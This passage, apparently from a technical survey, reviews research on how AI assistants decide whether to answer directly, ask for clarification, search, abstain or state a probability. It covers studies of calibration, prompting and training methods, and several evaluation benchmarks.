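The models' forecasts were still worse than stating 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. When the models gave a probability between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time. The models tended to follow recent price trends and agreed with each other on most questions, so 40 questions from one period provide few independent tests, and these results don't show that a user could profit by betting against the models. But the panel made their forecasts worse, and stating 50% would have served the user better.

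The scoring is hardest to defend for rain. The panel included a rain probability from a weather model, and such forecasts have some skill ten days ahead. An assistant that read 24% and answered "24%" responded correctly, but the scoring marked that answer as a failure. Aggarwal acknowledges this and calls rain the weakest of the four tests. The rain and sports questions also had no recorded outcomes, so nobody could check the probabilities.

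The proposed remedy is to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 artificial cases about things such as dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases include a useless panel, and each of these is paired with a case whose panel settles the question, so the model can't learn to decline whenever a panel appears. On the original 40 questions about shares, the trained model never committed to an answer, whatever data it was given. It also declined most unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency, sports and rain, but still answered questions that the panels could settle.

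Aggarwal tested whether the trained model had simply learned to decline any question about the future. The test used questions about the future that have definite answers, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and questions about the present that don't, such as the number on a covered die. The model declined none of the questions about the future and all of those about the present.

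The training was less reliable when the prompt required a fixed format with no room for reasoning. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across training runs. On unpredictable questions, the model often called the search tool when it should have declined. One version, trained without the 24 sports examples, committed to an answer on all 48 cryptocurrency and rain questions and gave a probability each time.

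A larger problem is that the model learned to decline a question about a covered die, although each face has a known probability of one in six. The training examples with answers used only two probabilities, 10% and 90%, so the model had little chance to learn anything in between. It would be better to train the model to state the known odds, using a proper scoring rule. The model would still have to recognize that the panel was useless, but it would give the user a probability.

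### Putting the probability into words

An assistant may express a forecast as a word such as "unlikely", but models often choose the wrong word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated forecasts, each a list of 100 estimates of the same probability. For each forecast, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The second choice matters because a 30% forecast with estimates from 28% to 32% is more certain than one with estimates from 10% to 50%.

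The researchers scored whether stronger words went with higher numbers. The best possible score was 1, and models lost points for phrases they never used. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70, and the other models scored lower. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however much the estimates varied. A different measure of certainty, based on how widely the estimates spread, raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, so its low score depends partly on how certainty is defined.

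Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the likelihood words with probability ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4's words were off by 8 percentage points on average, and those of most other models by 24 to 41 points. All the models tended to overstate how likely events were. Giving them the exact figures in place of the list didn't help, which suggests the difficulty is in choosing the word. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all had to choose from fixed lists, so the results may not apply to free writing by larger models.

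In the rain decision, a 24-point error would mean describing a 30% chance with a word for 54%. The second user, who should take protection only above 50%, would then pay for it needlessly. Even a well-chosen word loses information, because "unlikely" fits both 10% and 30%, which lie on opposite sides of the first user's 20% threshold. The assistant can avoid both problems by giving the number and adding a word only to explain it, though this doesn't ensure that people use the number well.

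### What the percentage refers to

A probability needs a reference class, the set of cases in which one counts how often the event happens. "30% chance of rain" could mean that it rains on 30% of October days in that town or on 30% of days with tomorrow's forecast. Both figures may be correct, but they usually differ, and the second is more useful because it draws on more information about tomorrow. The assistant should say which it is giving and define the event, as in "The forecast issued at 6:00 this morning gives a 30% chance of rain in the city between 8:00 and 18:00 tomorrow."

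Better data can make seemingly random outcomes partly predictable. Suppose it rains on 30% of days overall, but half of all days have a 10% chance of rain and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart is perfectly calibrated if he says 30% every day, and his expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who can tell them apart, and says 10% or 50% accordingly, has an expected score of 0.17. The user with the 20% threshold also benefits. He now pays 1 for protection on the 50% days and goes unprotected on the 10% days, when his expected loss is 0.5, so his average loss falls from 1 to 0.75.

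An assistant should look for a current forecast before it treats an outcome as chance. Ye and colleagues measure each forecast against the evidence available on its date, so the right probability for an event can change from week to week. For the same reason, the assistant should date any distribution it states and update it if the user comes back after new information has arrived.

Some events have no obvious reference class. An election between two particular candidates happens once, and past elections differ from it in ways that may matter. The assistant can still give a probability, but should describe it as a judgment and name the evidence behind it, such as polls or a prediction market. A single result can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Only a record of many such forecasts can show whether events the assistant gives a 30%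 chance happen about 30% of the time.

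## Prompting and training one model to choose among the responses

An assistant that can ask, search, abstain and state probabilities still has to pick one for each request. A developer can explain in a prompt how to choose, or train the model to do it. Training needs either examples labelled with the right response or a reward for good results.

### Belief-Augmented Generation

Belief-Augmented Generation, the method from Baan and colleagues, needs no training. It works in two rounds, the second of which is optional:

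1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and its ten answers, and describes three possible responses: a direct answer, a clarifying question or an abstention.
3. The model writes its choice, a short reason and a reply. The user sees only the reply.
4. If the reply was a clarifying question, the model samples ten new answers after the user responds. It answers if more than 70% of them agree, and otherwise abstains.

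For example, when asked "Who plays the queen on Game of Thrones?", Qwen3-14B answered Emilia Clarke in some samples and Lena Headey in others. The two play different queens, so the model asked which queen the user meant and offered those two as examples. Because the question was open, the user could name a third queen that the model had missed, Margaery Tyrell. The model then answered Natalie Dormer in nine of ten new samples and gave the user that name.

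Baan and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt. The basic one tells the model to answer if the samples are consistent and to abstain if they contradict each other too much. Another adds that a direct answer should represent the whole set of samples, and that the model should abstain only when there is no useful question to ask. The most elaborate one asks the model to group the samples by meaning and write an interpretation of the question that would lead to each group.

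The experiments used 1,832 AmbigQA questions and six models: three versions of OLMo, two of Qwen3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also played the user. It was given the intended reading of each question and replied "I don't know" to unhelpful clarifying questions, which happened about 5% of the time. One baseline answered every question directly, and another received instructions about asking and abstaining but no samples.

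With a second round and the best prompt for each model, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than with direct answers. Picking the best prompt after seeing the results overstates the gain, which averages about 14 points over all three prompts. The prompt mattered most for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy ranged from 40.8% to 60.2%, while Gemini's stayed between 68.4% and 69.8%.

### How much of the gain comes from abstaining

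Accuracy here excludes the questions on which a model abstained, while the direct baseline answers all of them. Declining hard questions therefore raises accuracy even if the number of right answers falls, so these gains don't mean that users received 18 more right answers per hundred questions.

Baan and colleagues found that all three responses contribute to the gain. Abstention accounts for most of it with the Qwen3 models, while Gemini's gain is spread more evenly. The table is consistent with this. Its middle columns show the accuracy of the models' ordinary direct answers on the questions that the method assigned to each response in the first round, averaged over the three prompts.

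| Model | Direct answers, all questions | Assigned to a direct answer | Assigned to a clarifying question | Assigned to abstention | Whole method, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 33.9% | 45.8% | 28.7% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| OLMo2 13B | 45.3% | 57.0% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 55.6% |
| OLMo3 7B | 24.7% | 36.9% | 13.9% | 11.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 57.2% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 68.5% | 16.5% | 12.2% | 63.8% |
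| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.3% | 33.5% | 19.5% | 69.8% |

The models were good at recognizing which questions they could answer. Qwen3-14B's ordinary answers were right on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer directly, more than the 63.8% it scored with the whole method. Its gain therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out questions it would have got wrong.

Abstention also helps to explain why the method beat direct answers by 15.1 points, even when those answers were to questions that spelled out the intended reading. The direct answers covered every question, including the ones the models knew nothing about. The baseline with instructions but no samples is a fairer comparison because it could abstain too. The best prompt with samples beat that baseline by 14 points on average, but by only 2.4 points with Gemini, the strongest model.

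### Invented ambiguities

The method is much worse at choosing between a clarifying question and an abstention. Across models and prompts, 53.5% to 76.7% of the questions sent for clarification were ambiguous, and both the lowest and highest figures came from the baseline without samples. With samples, the averages for the six models ranged from 55.1% to 63.9%.

About 55% of all the questions were ambiguous, so four of the six models did little better than picking questions at random. (Baan and colleagues give 58.5%, but that figure appears to include 170 questions with conflicting annotations, which they removed before the test.) With Gemini, adding the samples lowered the ambiguous share from 76.7% to 63.9%.

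A model can mistake its own errors for different interpretations of the question. Suppose it doesn't know who played a film character, and its samples name three different actors. When prompted to explain the disagreement, it may suggest that the film has several versions. Baan and colleagues found that models invented adaptations to explain such samples and asked the user about them. Such a question may confuse the user, and no reply can settle it. Prompting a model to give an interpretation for each group of answers encourages such inventions, because it can nearly always think of one.

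Context in the samples helps distinguish the two cases. Answers that begin "In the US" and "In Canada" suggest two readings, whereas two bare names could just as well be two guesses. Shorter samples take less compute to generate but often lose this context. When Baan and colleagues limited each sample to one sentence, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with the basic prompt fell from 60.2% to 46.1%. The effect varied, though, and one of the other prompts worked better for OLMo3 with short samples. A search would be a stronger check, since a film that exists leaves records, but the experiment did not include retrieval.

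### Prompts without samples

Prompts that take less compute have the model choose a response directly. Tang and colleagues wrote one that bases the choice on what the model can answer. It tells the model to answer even if other readings are plausible, unless it can reliably give a different answer for at least one of them. The model should abstain only if it can't answer under any reading. This avoids clarifying questions whose replies the model couldn't use. However, a user who meant a different reading gets a wrong answer, so the reply should state which reading it assumes.

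Li and colleagues use a customer service prompt that lets the model choose between acting, asking the user and verifying something. The model should verify whenever tools, policy documents or a calculation can supply the missing information, and ask only about what the user alone can decide.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a web-browsing assistant rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. It prompts the assistant to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option or probably had a particular one in mind. This is useful for requests such as "Name a moon of Mars", which leave the choice open on purpose. But the ratings may be unreliable, because models in ConfuseBench that had to name the source of their uncertainty attributed it to the user's wording far too often.

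### Training on labelled choices

Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, argues that prompting can't overcome a model's habit of answering. In the paper's example, a user who has worked somewhere for fourteen months asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the rule, which requires two years of service, and answers "yes" without asking how long the user has been employed. The model should answer if no detail is missing, ask if the user can supply the missing detail, and abstain if nobody in the conversation can.

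The training data comes from about 61,000 examples in four existing datasets, whose labels Baidya converted into the three choices:

- ShARC contains conversations about government rules. If the next step is a question to the user, the label is "ask".
- QuAC contains conversations about Wikipedia passages. Unanswerable questions become "abstain", and questions marked for a follow-up become "ask".
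- HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts. The label is always "answer".
- ContractNLI tests statements against nondisclosure agreements. The label is "abstain" if the agreement doesn't mention the point, and otherwise "answer".

Software also built a graph of the names and relations in the source documents. For each question, the model receives the relevant part of the graph, along with lists of known and missing details. It writes four steps of reasoning and then its choice of response, which a separate component carries out. Baidya trained Mistral 7B on 9,000 of these examples.

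The results use macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three choices and averages the scores. The trained model scored 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best system without training. But he tested the trained model on 5,218 examples and the other systems on a different set of 900 with equal numbers of each label, so the 20-point gap isn't a reliable measure of the benefit of training. The abstract also lists a fall in the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 33.8% among the trained model's results, but one of the untrained systems had the 33.8% rate.

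The trained model did reasonably well on "answer" (71.2%) and "abstain" (63.4%) but poorly on "ask" (32.6%). Its accuracy was 78.4% on single questions but only 25.6% in longer conversations, which is worse than choosing among the three responses at random. Baidya attributes the low accuracy in longer conversations to the 512-token input limit, which often cut off the earlier turns.

The data has deeper problems. A follow-up mark in QuAC means that the topic is worth pursuing, not that the question is unclear. One of the resulting "ask" examples is "Where was Bernie born?", which needs no clarification once the conversation has established who Bernie is. The model's input also contains information about the label, because it includes a list of missing details. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these lists under a rule that the list must be empty whenever the label is "answer". A deployed assistant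 would have to work out what is missing without knowing the right choice, so it would probably do worse.

"Abstain" here also means only that the supplied documents lack the answer. For one such question, about Iceland's GDP, the graph described the country's location and nickname. The model treated this as sufficient evidence, and the component that writes answers made up a figure. Abstaining would have been better, but a wider search would have found the GDP.

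Baidya's evidence doesn't show that training is necessary. He tested prompting with one small model and without sampled answers, whereas Belief-Augmented Generation got models of similar size to abstain mostly on questions they would have got wrong. One of his untrained systems, which applied fixed thresholds to search scores, recognized 40% of the "ask" cases, up from 2% for the basic system. But it recognized only 13.3% of the "abstain" cases, compared with 58.1% for the trained model.

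### Learning from cooperation

In *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues train a model without labelling the right choice. They use collaborative self-play, in which copies of one model work together and share a reward. The three copies of Gemma 2 9B differ only in their instructions and tools:

1. The asker receives a question but has no search tool. It can pass the question to two helpers. (Nobody asks the user anything.)
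2. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each decides whether to search, then gives either a confident answer or a hedge, which here is a guess marked as uncertain.
3. The asker sees both replies and gives a final answer.
4. The reward is the word overlap between the final answer and the reference answer, minus a small penalty for every search.

In one example, the question is who supplied the iron for the Eiffel Tower. The Wikipedia helper searches and answers "Forges de Pompey". The PubMed helper judges its source unsuitable and offers Australia only as a guess. The asker passes on the confident answer, which is correct. If both helpers had sounded equally confident, the asker would have had no basis for choosing between their answers, so all three benefit from honest hedging.

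Eisenstein and colleagues analyze when this incentive works, using a simplified game with two helpers. Suppose a search gives the right answer 80% of the time for the helper with the better source and 30% for the other. A guess is right 25% of the time, and searching lowers a helper's reward by 0.1. If both search, the asker picks at random and is right 55% of the time, so each helper gets 0.45. If only the better-placed helper searches, the asker is right 80% of the time, so that helper gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.8. The better-placed helper earns more by searching, and the other earns more by hedging, regardless of what its counterpart does. If the success rates were 80% and 75%, the game would have two stable outcomes, with either helper doing the searching, so a confident answer would no longer indicate the better source.

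The training questions came from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, and the more obscure half of PopQA, whose answers are in Wikipedia. The copies held 32 conversations for each question. Eisenstein and colleagues selected training examples from these by average reward, the method Berant and colleagues later used to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. After three rounds of this, Eisenstein's team tested the model alone.

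They compared it with the untrained model and with a version trained on labelled choices. They made the labels by sampling the model's own attempts and marking good answers as confident and poor ones as hedges. The table gives results for a single model with Wikipedia search. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the reference answer.

| Questions | Untrained: score | Searches | Self-play: score | Searches | Labelled choices: score | Searches |
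|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (used in training) | 33.8 | 99.5% | 32.1 | 48.0% | 29.3 | 18.8% |
| BioASQ (used in training) | 42.3 | 97.2% | 53.8 | 18.2% | 54.2 | 13.6% |
| Natural Questions (new) | 40.7 | 97.8% | 40.4 | 20.5% | 39.5 | 9.2% |
| EntityQuestions (new) | 52.1 | 99.4% | 43.4 | 36.2% | 37.3 | 13.1% |

Self-play cut searches by at least half on every dataset. On BioASQ, for which Wikipedia is a poor source, the score rose by 11.5 points because the model read fewer irrelevant passages. On Natural Questions, the score barely fell. But the self-play model searched too little on EntityQuestions, which covers obscure subjects that usually require a search, and as a result it scored 8.7 points below the untrained model. The version trained on labels searched even less and scored another 6.1 points lower.

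The model also learned to hedge on answers that were more likely to be wrong. Training on labelled choices taught this slightly better than self-play on the original datasets, but the gap was smaller on the new ones. To test why self-play had this effect, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated it with an asker that could see which helper had sent each reply. Because the asker could then choose by source, the helpers had less reason to hedge honestly, and their hedges predicted accuracy less well.

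### Comparing prompting, labels and rewards

TruthRL, self-play, and Berant and colleagues' method for questions and lists all train the model on the outcome of its response. Belief-Augmented Generation relies on a prompt, and PassiveQA relies on labelled choices.

| | Prompt with ten samples | Training on labelled choices | Training on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before use | Low, mainly testing the prompt | Labelling and a training run | Many simulated conversations and several training rounds |
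| Model calls per request | 11, or 22 with a second round | As few as one to choose and reply | As few as one to choose and reply |
| Labels | None to run it, but known answers to test it | The right choice for every example | Right answers, but not right choices |
| New tasks | No retraining, but results vary by model and prompt | Too few searches on EntityQuestions | Smaller loss on EntityQuestions, but still too few searches |

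No study compares all the methods on the same task. The self-play experiment comes closest because it tests three approaches with one model, but its prompted version had no samples to reason over and could not ask the user a question. In that experiment, training with rewards seemed to transfer better to new questions than training on labels, though the evidence comes mainly from one dataset.

Labels taken from an existing dataset also don't reflect what a particular model knows, and labels based on a model's own attempts need renewing when the model changes. Training with rewards adjusts to the model as it learns, but it helps only with responses that the reward scores properly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), for example, describes the usual reward for search assistants as giving an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

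*When2Call* (2025) uses preference training to teach a model to choose among four responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that it can't answer. Half of the training pairs set the right choice against one of the others. The other half pair a correct tool call with a faulty one, such as a call missing a required detail, so that the model keeps its skill at using tools. InteractDPO also trains on preference pairs, but it trains the content of a follow-up question rather than the choice among responses.

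A prompt is the better starting point for a developer with little traffic or no suitable data. Later, the developer can use the prompted model's choices as training examples, as Baan and colleagues suggest. Labelling 10,000 questions with 11 calls each takes 110,000 calls. If the trained model then saves ten calls per request, it makes up for those calls after 11,000 requests, not counting the training run. But the trained model will learn the prompted model's mistakes, so the developer should first remove invented ambiguities from the examples.

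### A stated distribution as one of the choices

No published system seems able to state a distribution as well as ask clarifying questions, look things up and abstain. Aggarwal's models could give a probability, search or abstain, but they could not ask the user questions. Baan and colleagues mention that their method could express uncertainty instead of abstaining, but they did not test this.

Without that option, a policy will mishandle questions about chance events. If ten sampled answers about a coin toss split between heads and tails, the Belief-Augmented Generation prompt would probably lead the model to abstain, even though the odds are known.

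A reward based on the Brier score could score these responses on one scale. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, minus 0.05 for a lookup, and a plain answer counts as a claim of 100%. With a 30% chance of rain, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and "no rain" earns 0.70. Repeating the lookup and then stating 30% earns 0.74. If the assistant is 50% sure who composed a piece, stating 50% earns 0.75, but a lookup that leads to a well-calibrated 90% earns 0.86. The assistant would learn to look up the composer and state the chance of rain. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way across all the responses.

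### A procedure for choosing

The results suggest an order of checks, although nobody has tested the whole sequence:

1. List the plausible readings of the request and draft several answers to each.
2. If the drafts for a reading disagree, or the fact may have changed recently, look it up. Drop any reading that depends on something the search shows doesn't exist. If there are too many readings to check, ask the user to narrow them down first.
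3. Compare the answers across the remaining readings. If they agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter. If they differ, list a few answers or ask which reading the user means. If one reading is much more likely, answer that one and state the assumption. Before an action that is hard to undo, ask.
4. If the outcome depends on chance, state the probabilities, using the best forecast available.
5. If a fact is still uncertain, answer only if confidence exceeds the threshold set by the penalty for errors. Otherwise abstain and say what is missing.

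If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, ten answers to the question as worded might all name Scarlett Johansson. By listing the possible readings, the assistant finds that the user could also mean the 1967 film. It can then look up that film's actor, Sterling Holloway, and give both names without asking which film the user meant.

The assistant should stop gathering information when another question or search is unlikely to help enough to justify the effort. Because the benefit is hard to estimate, a developer can also set a fixed limit, such as one clarifying question and three searches, and adjust it after testing. A search that returns the same passages as the last one is another reason to stop.

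If the user doesn't reply or can't answer a clarifying question, the assistant should list the main interpretations of the request with an answer for each, or answer the most likely one and state its assumption. If searches fail, it can give a partial answer or abstain. If the user requested an action that is hard to undo, it should take no action and tell the user what it needs to know.

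## Testing an assistant and the mismatches found

Two assistants can answer the same share of questions correctly and still fail in different ways. One may ask users to clarify requests that were already clear, while the other guesses what ambiguous ones mean. A test for mismatches therefore has to record what kind of response the assistant gave as well as whether its answer was right.

### Building the test

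Each test item contains one known source of uncertainty and is paired with a version that lacks it. If the assistant responds the same way to both, it isn't reacting to that source.

| Source | Item | Version without the uncertainty | Suitable response to the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" | The same question about the 1967 film | A question, both answers, or one answer with its assumption |
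| Missing knowledge | "Who composed the song 'Glad to Be Unhappy'?" | The same question with a passage that names Rodgers | A lookup |
| No answer exists | "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize?" | An abstention that corrects the premise |
| Chance | "What number will this die show?" | The same question after the roll, with the result supplied | One in six for each face |

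The test then has five steps:

1. Choose the items. For missing knowledge, use questions that this particular model usually gets wrong without a document and right with it.
2. Decide in advance which responses are suitable for each item. A company with written rules for its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, can check its choices against them.
3. Give the assistant a search tool and a simulated user who knows the intended reading. Use the same prompt as in the real product, because instructions can change the result. The ConfuseBench prompt, for example, led models to blame the user's wording far too often.
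4. Run both versions of every item several times.
5. Label the type of response separately from its correctness, and have people check a sample of the labels.

For chance questions, a third version with useless data is worth adding because fabricated evidence made some of Aggarwal's models more willing to predict.

### Equal accuracy with different mismatches

The next two tables use invented figures for two assistants, A and B. The test has 100 items for each source of uncertainty and 100 clear questions that both assistants can answer from memory. Each cell gives the number of responses from A, then from B.

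| Source | Direct answer | Question, full list or stated assumption | Lookup, then one answer | Abstention | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 10 / 60 | **90 / 30** | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Missing knowledge | 10 / 10 | 35 / 0 | **50 / 85** | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| No answer exists | 15 / 25 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 | **65 / 75** | 0 / 0 |
| Chance | 5 / 15 | 25 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 | **65 / 70** |
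| None | **80 / 90** | 20 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Suitable responses are in bold. If only those count as correct, each assistant gets 350 of 500 items right, an accuracy of 70%. Two rates for each type of response show the mismatches. The missing rate is how often the assistant didn't give the response when it was suitable, and the needless rate is how often it gave the response when it wasn't.

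| Response | Missing, A | Missing, B | Needless, A | Needless, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, list or assumption | 10% | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| Lookup | 50% | 15% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Abstention | 35% | 25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Assistant A often asks the user for facts it could have looked up, so its developer should work on the choice between asking and searching. Assistant B needs to get better at noticing ambiguity. The accuracy figures alone would give a developer no reason to treat the two assistants differently.

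A test needs both rates because an assistant can bring one to zero by always giving the response, and the other by never giving it. Published tests often report only one.

### Ambiguous questions answered directly

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they had to answer each question directly, and GPT-5 nano labelled their replies. The table shows results without retrieved passages.

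| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked the user: ambiguous questions | Asked the user: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
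| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

Nine of the ten models called more than half of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but none asked the user about more than 4.9% of them. Seven models answered over 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7%, for Qwen2.5-7B. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it.

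The second column weakens that conclusion, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did so almost as often as for the ambiguous ones, so its judgments hardly distinguished the two. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which separated them best, had a gap of only 24 percentage points between the two rates. If GPT-4.1 asked a question whenever it judged a request ambiguous, it would ask unnecessarily about half of the clear requests. These models did not reliably recognize ambiguity, and they also did not usually ask about it.

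Retrieved passages made clarifying questions rarer still. With passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones, so the passages reduced its needless questions more than its useful ones. Passages also made GPT-4o less likely to call an ambiguous question ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%), possibly because a relevant passage makes any question look answerable.

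The instruction to answer directly probably discouraged the models from asking questions, and the judge's labels are imperfect. By the judge's definitions, at least 99% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions should count as an answer with no question or refusal, but the judge put only 91.7% in that category. Most of the models have also since been replaced.

### Guesses that look like answers

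Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five more recent open models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They wrote two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one that didn't name the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Outcome | Complete question | Question with the subject removed |
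|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

All five models asked for clarification or declined at similar rates, from 31.7% to 35.9%. These rates are far higher than in Su and Cardie's test, but the questions here are also much easier to recognize as incomplete. "This chief" refers to somebody the user hasn't named. Many AmbigQA questions look complete until the reader learns that there are two films or two teams.

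When the models answered an incomplete question, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Wrong answers to incomplete questions had a hedge 27.3% of the time, not significantly more than the 22.3% for complete ones. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted what was missing. Sadi and colleagues identified these answers by searching for particular wordings, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

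The system prompt instructed the models to give accurate and concise answers, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting. Both may have encouraged guessing. Fourteen of the questions also referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see, so even their complete versions had no proper answer. Without those questions, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

A test can penalize the right response, as Sadi and colleagues' first set of labels did. Both raters had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit changed 247 labels, 238 of them for incomplete questions. Those 238 replies account for all but one of the incomplete questions that ended without an answer, so before the audit, asking for clarification would not have raised a model's score. The raters had agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned, but this didn't reveal the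 mistake because they were applying the same wrong rule.

### Vague instructions and similar objects

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it from 24 pieces and place it. The researchers rewrote each instruction at four levels of ambiguity, from overly specific to vague, and asked each model for its probability that each piece was the intended one.

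As instructions became vaguer, all three models became more uncertain and placed fewer pieces. The share of turns with a placement fell by about 24 percentage points per step for the newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but only 9 for GPT-4.1.

The models were much worse at detecting ambiguity that came from the other pieces. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the intended one, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models became only slightly more uncertain and, in nearly every case, placed pieces as often as before. They tended to move their confidence from the right piece to a single lookalike, although they should have spread it over several. An entropy threshold would therefore miss many of these errors.

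With images of the original puzzles, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%, so the rate did not rise steadily with newer models. GPT-5's questions were fairly well targeted, since it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original recordings had placed the wrong piece and on 11.1% of those where that model had placed the right one. With text descriptions instead of images, GPT-5 asked more often overall, but the difference between the two kinds of turn was no longer significant.

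### Questions that call for abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively from 20 datasets. It groups them into six scenarios, which call for different responses.

| Scenario in AbstentionBench | Response that fits |
|---|---|
| No agreed answer exists | Say that nobody knows |
| The question has a false premise | Correct the premise |
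| The answer may have changed since training | Look it up |
| The answer depends on personal views | Set out the main views |
| The background supplied lacks a key detail | Ask for the detail, or answer for each case |
| The user's intention is unclear | Ask, or answer every reading |

AbstentionBench counts all of these responses as abstention except definite answers, including those that come from a successful lookup. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention the dog's weight. "I don't know" and "How much does your dog weigh?" earn the same credit, although only the second helps the user. The benchmark can therefore detect unjustified answers, but not mismatches among the other responses. It also has no separate category for uncertainty that comes from chance.

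The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo. They did well on some questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on the average. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

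In two pairs of models, training to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models were DeepSeek R1 Distill, based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Their reasoning often included doubt, but they still ended with a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason at greater length, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of math problems and less often on another. Changing the reasoning effort of o1 had mixed effects. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

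A system prompt that described when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more often, without many needless abstentions. Two pairs of models from early 2025 are weak evidence about current reasoning models, but the result is a good reason to repeat an abstention test whenever a developer changes a model's reasoning training or token budget.

### Removing the right option

Another way to make a pair is to delete the right option from a multiple-choice question. The model should choose the right option in the original version and reject every option in the altered one. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) did this with a prompt that warned of a penalty and allowed the model to say that no option was valid. The tested models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. On one set of questions, GPT-5 answered 98.3% of the originals correctly but chose a wrong option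 for 11.6% of the questions after the right one was deleted.

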